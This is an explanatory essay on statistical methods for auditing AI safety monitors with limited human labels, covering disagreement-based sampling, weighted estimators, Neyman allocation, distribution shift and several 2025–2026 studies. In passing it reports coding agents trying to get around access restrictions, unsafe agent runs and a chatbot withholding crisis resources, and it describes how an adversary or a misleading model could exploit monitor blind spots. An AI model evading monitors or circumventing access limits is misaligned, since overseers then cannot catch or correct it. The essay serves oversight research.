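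In *The Speed-up Factor*, Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) measured this share on audio, image, text and tabular data. It stayed roughly constant as the classifiers improved, and it was often close to 1. One of their two estimation methods gave values from 0.63 to 2.62 across 46 comparisons between a query rule and random sampling. The query rule needed fewer labels in 24 of them. Uncertainty sampling needed fewer in three of its eight comparisons. BALD had some of the best results, on a small table of image features, and the worst, on a large set of photographs. The extreme values are uncertain, and the other method gave 1.78 instead of 2.62.

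Theory predicts a constant share when no classifier is perfect. The rule then needs about θν times as many labels as random sampling, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and ν is the best classifier's error rate, so the saving can be small. In the TikTok task, the expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 11.7% of comments. If the best classifier made errors that often, a disagreement coefficient of about 8.5 would eliminate the saving. The linear separator with 100 features discussed earlier had a coefficient between 8 and 31.

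The experiments also test entropy sampling and BALD, which are shortcuts for neural networks that the theorems about CAL do not cover. Most of the experiments described here stopped at between 120 and 1,400 labels, whereas the bound for the 100-feature separator becomes useful only after several times 2,500.

Small pools limit the saving, but most audits would not face this limit. CAL needed only 28 labels for a million transcripts in the earlier example because it could skip nearly all of them. Uy's tumour data left only 455 cases to choose from. The advantage in those runs fell from 2.5 points at 35 labels to 0.3 points at 400, when both methods had labelled 88% of the same pool and their results could hardly differ. The operator of a widely used model has far more transcripts to choose from. Whether that produces larger savings depends on other limits, such as the consistency of reviewers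 and the accuracy of the best classifier, which a bigger pool does not improve.

### Tests closer to an audit

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested whether an inspector can examine only some of an agent's actions. The inspector is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the experiment measures savings in model calls, not human labels. Written rules determine which actions it examines. For example, one kind of rule sends an action to the inspector if the agent has read sensitive data and is about to transmit something. Another copy of Claude refined these rules and the inspector's instructions on a separate set of tasks.

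The test used 149 recorded agent runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Inspections per run | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every action | 8.15 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Gate before refinement | 6.64 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Gate after refinement | 2.33 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The refined gate reduced inspections by 71% and halved the false alarms, but the system detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. Full inspection caught ten unsafe runs that the gated system missed. In five of those, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks logged without the button's text. In the other five, the inspector examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently, so better selection alone would not have helped.

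Several details make the saving hard to apply to human audits. The correct answers came from an automatic check and a GPT-4.1 judge, with no human labels. In 14 of the 59 detections, the only evidence was that Anthropic's safeguards refused to process the transcript, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a flag. Without those refusals, detection could fall to 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for full inspection. On a separate validation set, the refined system wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs. Zhang and colleagues also did not test inspecting randomly chosen actions, so how much the gate improved on chance is unknown.

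*Hodoscope* (2026) compares its selection method with random sampling. The method groups agents' actions and ranks highest the kinds that are much more common in one group than in the others. In a test where 1.1% of actions were misbehaviour, a reviewer following this ranking found the first example at the 4th action, compared with the 91st under random sampling. A version that selected only for variety did worse than random sampling in two of the test environments. The experiment measures how quickly a reviewer finds one example, which is useful for starting an audit, but it does not test whether the labels would improve a monitor.

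*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes OpenAI's test of active learning on its own live traffic. The content filter started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, the current filter scored 500,000 samples of production traffic, and OpenAI chose some of them for labelling. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones. After three rounds, the filter trained on the actively chosen samples had improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples. The results may differ from those of the TikTok study because OpenAI was searching unfiltered traffic, in which undesired content was rare.

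The clearest measurement of how well disagreement directs human review comes from medicine. *EviSearch* (2026) uses AI agents to extract results from clinical trials into a table, and sends reviewers the cells selected by disagreement-based triage. These made up 15.6% of the table, and reviewing them raised its accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%. Reviewing the same number of random cells raised it to only 93.00%, so disagreement led reviewers to about 2.7 times as many errors. But more than half of the errors were in cells the triage had not selected. To reach 98.04%, people had to review 63.4% of the table, including the cells that both agents had left empty.

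## Can labels chosen by disagreement show how often a model misbehaves?

Labels chosen only by disagreement cannot show how often a model misbehaves. The auditor never labels transcripts in the agreement region, so the labels give no information about violations there, and no later calculation can supply it. To estimate the violation rate, the auditor must give every transcript some chance of being labelled and know what that chance was. The chances can differ widely between transcripts, and an auditor who chooses them well needs far fewer labels than one who samples uniformly at random.

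### The rate among selected transcripts

In the first section's invented day of traffic, 0.2% of a million transcripts contain violations. An auditor who spends all 1,000 labels on transcripts from the middle band, where the monitor is least certain, finds violations in 40% of those transcripts. In the top band, the figure is 90%.

Published figures vary just as much with the choice of conversations. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to be conscious. Their best detector flagged 14.9% of responses in a collection of conversations linked to delusions, but only 1.5% in randomly sampled English conversations from WildChat, a large public collection. People then checked some of the flagged responses, and in one small set 96.6% of the flags were right. The researchers point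 out that checking only flagged responses can't show how many cases the detector missed or how common the behaviours are. OpenAI's counts of monitor alerts have the same limitation.

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, avoided the problem by keeping two samples apart. They measured how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something outside the current thread. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, 3.4% did. That gave them only 40 examples to study, so they searched for more and left those out of the 3.4%.

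### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

An auditor can also get a rate from a lopsided sample, as long as the lopsidedness is known. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the auditor's procedure sends transcript *i* to a reader, and let *N* be the number of transcripts. The inverse-probability estimator, which statisticians also call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ* over the labelled transcripts.

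Suppose a committee of monitors disagrees about 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and 40 of those are violations. The committee agrees that the other 900 are harmless, but 9 of them are also violations, so the true rate is 4.9%. The auditor labels each disputed transcript with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10, which takes about 140 labels. If the auditor finds 20 violations among the disputed transcripts and one among the rest, the raw rate is 21 in 140, or 15%. Weighting each violation by the inverse of its labelling probability counts the disputed ones twice and the other one ten times. The estimate is then 20 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 50 violations in 1,000 transcripts, or 5.0%.

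Transcript *i* adds *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ* to the sum with probability π*ᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π*ᵢ* × *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ* = *yᵢ*. The sum is therefore right on average as long as every probability is above zero.

Any single estimate can still be far off, especially if some transcripts have a very small chance of being labelled. If the auditor had labelled each of the 900 agreed transcripts with probability 1/100, a single violation found among them would have counted as 100 and raised the estimate from 4% to 14%.

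### What no weighting can recover

The proof fails when π*ᵢ* is zero, and avoiding the division by zero would not fix the problem. Suppose a rule never requests labels for a group of transcripts that makes up a share *a* of traffic. Two deployments could have the same transcripts, and the same correct labels outside the group, while every transcript in the group is a violation in one deployment and none is in the other. The rule would collect the same labels from both, even though their violation rates differ by *a*.

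The rule makes the same selections in both deployments because none of the labels it uses differ between them. The auditor therefore gets the same data, and any formula gives the same estimate. But the true rates differ by *a*, so the estimate must be wrong by at least *a*/2 in one of the deployments. If the rule involves chance, the same argument applies to the average estimate. Collecting more labels does not help, since none will come from the group.

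Suppose that, in the invented day, the committee agrees that all 997,000 low-scoring transcripts are harmless. Even by labelling all of the other 3,000, people would learn only that the violation rate is between 0.17% and 99.87%. The auditor would have good reason to expect a rate near the bottom of that range, but only because they trust the committee. CAL (the original disagreement-based rule) guarantees that the committee is right where it agrees by assuming that one of its classifiers is perfect, which nobody can check from labels in the disagreement region alone. CAL does label transcripts of every kind before that region shrinks, but only a handful of them.

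The importance-weighted method of Beygelzimer and colleagues also can't reliably estimate the violation rate. It weights each label by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing that transcript for labelling, but *p* falls to zero where all the remaining classifiers give the same score. This doesn't affect how the classifiers rank against each other, but the violation rate depends on the mistakes they all share.

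### Neyman allocation

Some sampling plans are designed for estimating rates. The simplest divides the traffic into groups, or strata, such as bands of monitor score, and has people read a random sample from each. Suppose stratum *h* holds *Nₕ* transcripts and receives *nₕ* of the *n* labels. Write σ*ₕ* for the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)) if a share *pₕ* of them are violations. The estimated number of violations then has a variance of about

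*V* = the sum over strata of *Nₕ*²σ*ₕ*²/*nₕ*.

One more label in stratum *h* lowers *V* by about *Nₕ*²σ*ₕ*²/*nₕ*². Under the best plan this gain is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the auditor could lower *V* by moving a label from a stratum where it gains little to one where it gains more. So *Nₕ*σ*ₕ*/*nₕ* is the same everywhere, and each stratum's labels are proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

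*nₕ* = *n* × *Nₕ*σ*ₕ* / (the sum of *N*σ over all strata).

This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The table works it out for the invented day.

| Monitor's score | Transcripts (*N*) | Violation rate | σ | *N* × σ | Labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 90% | 0.300 | 300 | 16 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 40% | 0.490 | 980 | 53 |
| Low | 997,000 | 0.03% | 0.017 | 17,292 | 931 |

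A disagreement-based rule would put the whole budget into the middle band. Neyman allocation puts 93% of it into the low band, which is so large that slight uncertainty about its violation rate affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the other bands. The resulting estimate has a standard error, or typical distance from the true 2,000 violations, of about 590. With 1,000 random labels the standard error would be about 1,410, and random sampling would need nearly six times as many labels to match Neyman allocation.

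One day's estimate is still rough. On about three days in four, the 931 labels in the low band will include no violations, and when one appears, it counts as more than 1,000 violations in the estimate. After a month, the standard error of the daily average is about 107, compared with 258 for random sampling.

The auditor has to guess the violation rates in advance, usually from the monitor's scores. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, unless the auditor guesses that a band contains no violations. The formula then gives that band no labels, so the estimate leaves out any violations in it.

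### Active testing

People who test language models also have more questions than they can get graded. In active testing, a surrogate model that takes less compute to run predicts which questions the tested model is likely to get wrong, and the tester selects more of those. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made each question's chance of selection proportional to how much the surrogate's predictions differed from the tested model's. Questions on which the two models agree can still be selected, but less often.

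The plain average over the chosen questions is biased, so each result gets a weight. If the tester draws *M* questions from *N* without replacement, and the *m*-th had probability *q* of being the one chosen at that step, its weight is

1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

When every remaining question is equally likely to be picked, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. Questions less likely to be picked than that get more weight.

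The method lowered the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across four text-classification datasets, four model set-ups and budgets of up to 400 labels. Reductions were typically between 25% and 50%, and the largest was about 80%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size. Another version, which also used the surrogate's predictions in place of the human labels in the estimate itself, did much worse in most of the tests.

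On a set of film reviews, the larger surrogate did badly at testing a model of the same size, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. Auditors who sample surprising cases more often will also sample more labelling mistakes, and the weights can magnify their effect.

These were classification tasks, where the model picks from a short list of answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried the same weighted estimator on models that write out their answers. It did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks, even with an improved measure of uncertainty. They attribute this to the weights, because the surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions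 had a small chance of selection, and therefore a huge weight whenever they were selected.

Their own method, published in May 2026, uses strata instead:

1. A small surrogate model answers every question ten times.
2. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates their semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread out.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are split into four more by their entropy.
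4. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to *N* × (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75), where *p* is the average share of the surrogate's answers that match its most common one. Every stratum gets at least one label.

The 0.75 ensures that some labels still go to questions on which the surrogate is always consistent, because it may also always be wrong on them. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however good or bad the strata are, as long as each contains at least one label. The method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones.

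That is much less than the saving in the invented day, and better allocation would not have closed the gap. In one of their tests, the squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, and perfect knowledge of each stratum's spread would have lowered it only to 82.8%. The strata limited the saving, because semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones far less sharply than the invented monitor separates violations from harmless transcripts. All the benchmarks also had answers that a program could check, which is rarely true of safety policies.

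### Correcting a monitor's count

Prediction-powered inference starts from the monitor's count and uses human labels to correct it. If *G* is the monitor's verdict on a transcript and *H* is the human's, the estimate is the average of *G* over all transcripts plus an estimate of the average of *H* − *G*, which comes from the labelled transcripts weighted by 1/π.

Suppose the monitor in the invented day flags only the top band. Over a month, it flags 0.1% of 30 million transcripts. People read 30,000 transcripts drawn at random and find, on average, 33 violations that the monitor missed and 3 false alarms. The correction is (33 − 3)/30,000, or 0.1%. Adding it to the monitor's 0.1% gives the true rate of 0.2%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 50,000 random labels without the monitor.

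A weaker monitor can make the estimate worse. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheap rater improves a randomly sampled estimate only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the human labels, by a margin that depends on its cost. At a base rate of 0.1%, that variance is about 0.1%, so the monitor has to be wrong on fewer than one transcript in a thousand. The monitor in the earlier example, which catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts, is wrong on about 5% of transcripts, fifty times that limit. An auditor would do better to ignore the monitor's count of violations and use its flags to divide the transcripts into two strata. Neyman allocation would then send about 315 of 1,000 labels to flagged transcripts and 685 to the rest, making the estimate as precise as one from about 2,500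 random labels.

If the monitor is good enough, the next choice is how to divide money between the two raters. With *c* for the monitor's cost per transcript divided by the human's, the best fixed share of monitored transcripts for people to read is

√(*c* × MSE/(Var(*H*) − MSE)),

where MSE is the monitor's mean squared error. For the monitor that flags the top band, at a thousandth of the human cost, this comes to about 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a plan that varies the share from case to case, in proportion to the square root of the monitor's expected squared error, with a maximum of 1 and never zero.

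They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For an estimate within about 5 percentage points, the varying plan needed 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have used. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed 50%. The expensive rater in both tests was another language model, so neither figure measures a saving in human labels. In a third test, with human labels, varying the share did little better than keeping it fixed. The cheap rater's confidence predicted its errors poorly, and a plan based on its true errors would often have done much better.

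### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used both selected cases and a random sample to audit Ash, a deployed mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work at the company. The aim was to find how often a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Ash can offer these in conversation, and a separate safety classifier can display them in a banner.

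They drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language-model judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's threshold | At least 1 of 4 readings | At least 3 of 4 readings |
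| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as at risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The threshold rose in December because the clinicians could not keep up with September's false alarms. All three failures involved self-injury. In one, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no helpline.

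Stamatis and colleagues report 3 failures in 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. The 800 mixes two thresholds, and clinicians never read the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught. The same three failures are 3.75% of the 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed as at-risk, and 0.015% of all 20,000. The 0.015% figure assumes there were no failures in the thousands of conversations nobody read.

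The random sample addresses that assumption. Clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. Six of the 600 users were at risk, and all six had received crisis resources. The judge had flagged those six conversations and five others in which the clinicians found no risk.

An auditor who finds no failures in 600 random conversations can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.5%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three, and 3/600 is 0.5%.

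So the sample makes it unlikely that more than about 100 of the 20,000 conversations were failures. There could still have been 50, many times the three found through the judge's flags. The bound also covers all conversations, and only about 1% of them involved a user at risk, so an overall failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed about half of those users. Ash succeeded with all six at-risk users in the sample, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among such users. To lower the bound for all conversations to 0.015%, clinicians would have had to read 20,000 of them and find no failures.

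Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 total failures. They get the upper figure by dividing the three known failures by 54.1%, the lowest share of at-risk conversations that the judge plausibly catches. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it catches, which is doubtful because indirect language could cause both the judge and Ash to miss signs of risk. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code. Ash interpreted them correctly that time and gave crisis resources.

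### When the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern

Auditors often want to compare violation rates between groups, such as short and long sessions or an old model and a new one. A monitor whose overall accuracy looks acceptable can still get these comparisons badly wrong. Suppose 0.1% of both short and long sessions are violations and the monitor catches 80% of them, but its false-positive rate is 1% on short sessions and 3% on long ones. It will flag 1.1% of short sessions and 3.1% of long ones, so violations will appear almost three times as common in long sessions.

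*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) documents a real case of this in 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. Among comments that people considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 according to the human labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. All seven language models in the study over-flagged news comments containing "you", but Haiku did not do this in conversations with chatbots, so audits of AI transcripts will probably encounter different biases.

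Checking the model's overall agreement with people would not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) could still report any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The textbook remedy, measuring the model's error rates on a random sample and adjusting for them, more than doubled Haiku's false rise, to 2.02 points. This adjustment assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere, and here they were not.

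Yue and Vance advise researchers to use the model to help choose which comments people label, but to let the human labels determine the result. Their method, Threadsafe, starts with a small pilot sample, then collects labels in four waves. It favours comments that strongly affect the final estimate and whose labels are hard to predict. It chooses at least 10% of each wave uniformly at random, so every comment has some chance of selection. The final estimate corrects the model's predictions using human labels weighted by 1/π, where π is the comment's chance of selection, as in prediction-powered inference. For trends like this one, the estimate is unbiased even if the model knows the correct labels and chooses its scores to mislead the audit. Such a model could still waste labels, but the random share limits how many.

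In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time and were about a quarter narrower than those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend. The same labels also gave a sound estimate of the overall toxicity rate, although they were not chosen for that purpose.

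## Does the guarantee survive a change in the mix of transcripts?

The guarantee holds in full only if one of the candidate classifiers is right about every transcript, including kinds that have not arrived yet. In that case, the labels CAL infers stay correct, and a new mix causes only extra label requests and some temporary mistakes. Otherwise, a new mix can make the inferred labels wrong without triggering any new label requests. The table shows which assumption each common deployment event breaks.

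| Event | What changes in the log | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Familiar kinds of transcript arrive in different proportions | One distribution |
| New product | Kinds of transcript arrive that nobody has labelled | One distribution |
| New model version | Violations become more or less common, or take new forms | One distribution |
| Burst of linked agent runs | Many near-copies of one transcript arrive together | Independence |
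| Revised policy | Some transcripts have a different correct label | Fixed labels |

Google DeepMind uses activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Some standard probes average their scores over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt, so 100 harmful tokens among 10,000 make up only 1% of the average. The team designed probes that use the highest-scoring parts of the prompt instead, partly because training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

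Users' behaviour changes too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that as attacks on a model's safeguards changed over ten months, the share of them a detector caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Operators also change the mix. For example, after OpenAI rewrote its developer prompt, its coding agents tried to get around access restrictions less often. The four linked runs in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents were a small burst of dependent transcripts. The results on covariate shift don't apply to a revised policy, because they assume that each transcript's correct label stays the same.

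### When one classifier is always right

Yang (2011), in *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution*, studied CAL on a stream in which every transcript may come from a different mix. CAL's inferred labels remain correct because the perfect classifier is always among the classifiers that agree on them, whichever mix a transcript comes from.

CAL can need extra labels after the mix changes. In the earlier example, the true cut-off was 0.62, and CAL had narrowed it to between 0.60 and 0.70. If a new product then produced a million transcripts with scores spread evenly over that range, CAL would need about 27 more labels to find the cut-off within it, as many as when it started with no information.

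The monitor may also make mistakes while CAL is searching, because Yang assumes that the learner has to give a verdict on each transcript before it can request the label, as a live monitor does. An offline auditor can wait for the human label before recording a verdict. Yang points out that CAL then makes no mistakes, with the same number of labels.

For a live monitor, the number of mistakes depends on how varied the mixes can be. Yang measures the difference between two mixes by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of traffic they give to any one set of transcripts. A family of mixes is totally bounded if, for every tolerance ε, there is a finite list of reference mixes such that every mix in the family is within ε of at least one of them. For any such family, Yang proves that the expected share of transcripts CAL gets wrong falls towards zero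 as the number of transcripts grows. The share that needs labels also falls towards zero if the largest disagreement coefficient in the family grows more slowly than 1/ε.

A second theorem gives a rate for families in which the list needs at most about ε^(−*m*) reference mixes, where *m* is larger the more ways the mix can vary. Ignoring logarithms, learning one reference mix costs about *d* mistakes, where *d* is the VC dimension, so the whole list costs about *d*ε^(−*m*). Treating each real mix as its nearest reference adds about ε*T*. A smaller ε makes the list longer, and a larger one makes the approximation worse. The two costs balance when ε is about (*d*/*T*)^(1/(*m*+1)), which gives

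*M* ≈ *d*^(1/(*m*+1)) · *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)).

The bound on the number of labels is θ times as large. If deployment only ever switches among a fixed number of mixes, *m* is 0, and only *d* and logarithms remain. For a million transcripts and *d* = 1, the formula gives about 1,000 mistakes when *m* is 1, about 32,000 when *m* is 3 and about 250,000 when *m* is 9. For linear separators and most other geometric classes, no method can do better in general, because Yang proves that for every active learner there is a family and a sequence of mixes on which it makes at least on the order of *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)) mistakes. Keeping the mistakes that low also takes at least on the order of that many labels.

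Mistakes can grow in proportion to *T* even when the mix changes slowly. Yang describes an earlier model of drift that allowed this, although each mix had to be close to the one before. An adversary can cause it by gradually moving traffic into whatever region the classifiers still disagree about. With cut-offs, the adversary could send a transcript that scores 0.5, then repeatedly send one from the middle of the range still in doubt. If the true cut-off is equally likely to lie on either side each time, the monitor is wrong about half the time and CAL requests every label. If the monitor records scores to three decimal places, no scores are left in doubt after about ten transcripts, but the adversary can continue for far longer against a monitor with many features.

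Yang extends these results to noisy labels, provided the class contains the classifier that gives every transcript its more likely label. When the mix changes, noise raises the bounds on both mistakes and labels. If *m* = 1 and the share of transcripts whose label probabilities are within *t* of an even split is at most proportional to *t*, the bound on extra mistakes grows like *T*^(2/3) and the bound on labels like θ*T*^(5/6). For a million transcripts, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes and 100,000θ labels, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Yang's lower bound on mistakes grows only like *T*^(1/2) in this case, so a better method may exist.

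### When the best classifier depends on the mix

Real monitors seldom meet that condition, and without it the best classifier can change when the mix does. This happens in the earlier example with four groups of transcripts when group B shrinks and group C grows, even though the correct label of every transcript stays the same.

| Group | Scores | Correct labels | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
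| A | Near 0 | No violations | 45% | 45% |
| B | Around 0.3 | All violations | 5% | 1% |
| C | Around 0.5 | Violations in the upper half only | 5% | 10% |
| D | Near 1 | All violations | 45% | 44% |

A cut-off between A and B is wrong about the lower half of C, which is 2.5% of traffic before the change and 5% after it. A cut-off in the middle of C is wrong about B, which is 5% before and 1% after. The change therefore moves the best cut-off from between A and B to the middle of C.

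A noise-tolerant rule with enough evidence from the old mix will already have discarded the cut-offs in C. The remaining cut-offs all classify every transcript in C as a violation, so the rule infers that label and requests no labels there. The monitor's error rate doubles without any new labels to reveal it. If another new product generated only transcripts like those in the lower half of C, the monitor would be wrong every time, and the rule would still request no labels.

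The damage is limited if the mix changes only moderately. When no kind of transcript becomes more than *w* times as common as before, no classifier's error rate can rise by more than a factor of *w*:

err(*h*) on the new mix ≤ *w* × err(*h*) on the old mix.

In the example, *w* is 2. An auditor who expects the share of coding sessions to triple, with no change in what those sessions contain, can use the inequality to calculate a limit on how much worse the monitor could get. For transcripts of a kind that never arrived before, *w* is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

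A burst of linked runs can also lead a noise-tolerant rule to discard the best classifier, because the rule treats each transcript as separate evidence. The slack calculated earlier was about 6 percentage points after 100,000 transcripts. If 10,000 of those were near-copies of one agent run that the best classifier gets wrong, they could raise its measured error rate by as much as 10 points, and the rule might discard it permanently. CAL cannot discard the best classifier this way while its assumptions hold.

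### Unfamiliar transcripts

A true version space usually contains classifiers that disagree about new kinds of transcript. For example, linear separators might have a feature that counts browser actions when no labelled transcript contains any. The feature is zero in all the labelled transcripts, so its weight doesn't affect how well a separator fits the labels. The version space therefore includes some separators with a large positive weight, which flag almost any transcript with browser actions, and others with a large negative weight, which flag almost none. Because these separators disagree about the first transcript with browser actions, CAL requests a label for it.

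A committee of trained models may agree about a transcript that contains browser actions even if no training transcript did. In a linear model, ordinary training changes a feature's weight only in response to examples in which the feature is present. If every member starts with a weight near zero for browser actions, those weights stay near zero throughout training. The members then judge the transcript by its familiar features and may all confidently give the same wrong answer.

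Unanimous answers from language models can be unreliable even when the mix of transcripts stays the same. In Kohli's test, 9% of the nine judges' unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.01% if the judges had made their mistakes independently. Choosing stronger models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Adding another type of automatic judge, such as a decision model, may also help little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

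In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how useful disagreement is on unfamiliar cases, using models that predict properties of compounds in materials science. They left every compound containing a particular element out of the training data, then added compounds with that element, chosen either at random or by how uncertain the models were. Models trained without iron compounds still did fairly well on them, with an average error in formation energy of 0.064 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.037 on familiar compounds. Models trained without fluorine compounds had an average error of 1.091 on them, about 30 times the error on familiar compounds.

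For predicting formation energy, random selection worked at least as well as selection by disagreement within committees of decision-tree models, for both fluorine and iron compounds. With ensembles of neural networks, random selection did at least as well for fluorine compounds until about a fifth of the new data had been added. For iron compounds, which were more familiar to the models, disagreement sometimes did better on average, but the error bars overlapped. Disagreement was therefore least useful for fluorine, the element the models had most to learn about. These tasks involved predicting numbers, so the results do not show how often committees of monitors would fail.

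Correcting the models' confidence did not reliably help either. Dale and colleagues adjusted the uncertainty estimates to match the errors on familiar compounds, which sometimes made the estimates worse on unfamiliar ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that answer when confidence is high and abstain otherwise, much as a query rule infers some labels and asks people for the rest. They explain that common corrections raise or lower confidence but keep the cases in the same order. If a correction changes two scores from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.6, an auditor who reads the least certain transcripts first will still read the same one first.

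Rabanser and Papernot also measured how far selective classifiers fell short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. The shortfall grew as they corrupted test images more severely, and it was larger on cancer scans from a hospital system absent from the training data. The classifiers now made errors with high confidence, so abstaining when uncertain no longer removed those errors.

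There is also evidence that uncertainty can remain useful after a shift. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used only when the probe's score was neither very high nor very low (about 8% of prompts). The combination had a lower error rate than either alone. All the test sets differed from the training data, though the error bars were wide. Like uncertainty sampling, such a system never rechecks a prompt that the probe confidently misclassifies.

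### Reusing labels from flagged cases

Most companies have many labels for transcripts that a monitor flagged and few for the rest. Training on these labels without correction would create a distribution shift even if the traffic never changed. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) notes that active selection has the same effect, because the labelled cases no longer represent the unlabelled ones.

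Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2018), in *Active Learning with Logged Data*, combine such labels with new ones chosen by a disagreement-based rule. Suppose the old log contains *m* transcripts, and people labelled a transcript like *x* with probability *Q*₀(*x*). A further *n* transcripts then arrive, and people label each with probability *Q*₁(*x*). Every label gets the weight

1 / (*m* *Q*₀(*x*) + *n* *Q*₁(*x*)),

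which is the inverse of the number of labels the two phases would have produced if every transcript had been like *x*.

For example, an operator might have 9,000 old transcripts, of which people read all the flagged ones and 1% of the others, and 1,000 new transcripts, of which they read a random half. Weighting each phase separately would make an old unflagged label count for 100 transcripts and a new one for 2. With the combined weights, every unflagged label counts for 10,000/(90 + 500), or about 17. The estimate of a classifier's error rate is still right on average, but it depends much less on a handful of old labels. If people had read no unflagged transcripts in the first phase, each new unflagged label would count for 20, and the method would still work. The operator can therefore keep the labels from an audit of flagged cases, provided that the new phase covers the kinds of transcript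 the old one missed.

The method also uses the old labels to narrow down the version space at the start, and it requests fewer new labels for kinds of transcript that people often labelled before. The guaranteed saving depends on how often people labelled the least-labelled kind of transcript still in dispute. If they never labelled one of the disputed kinds, the old labels do not lower the bound.

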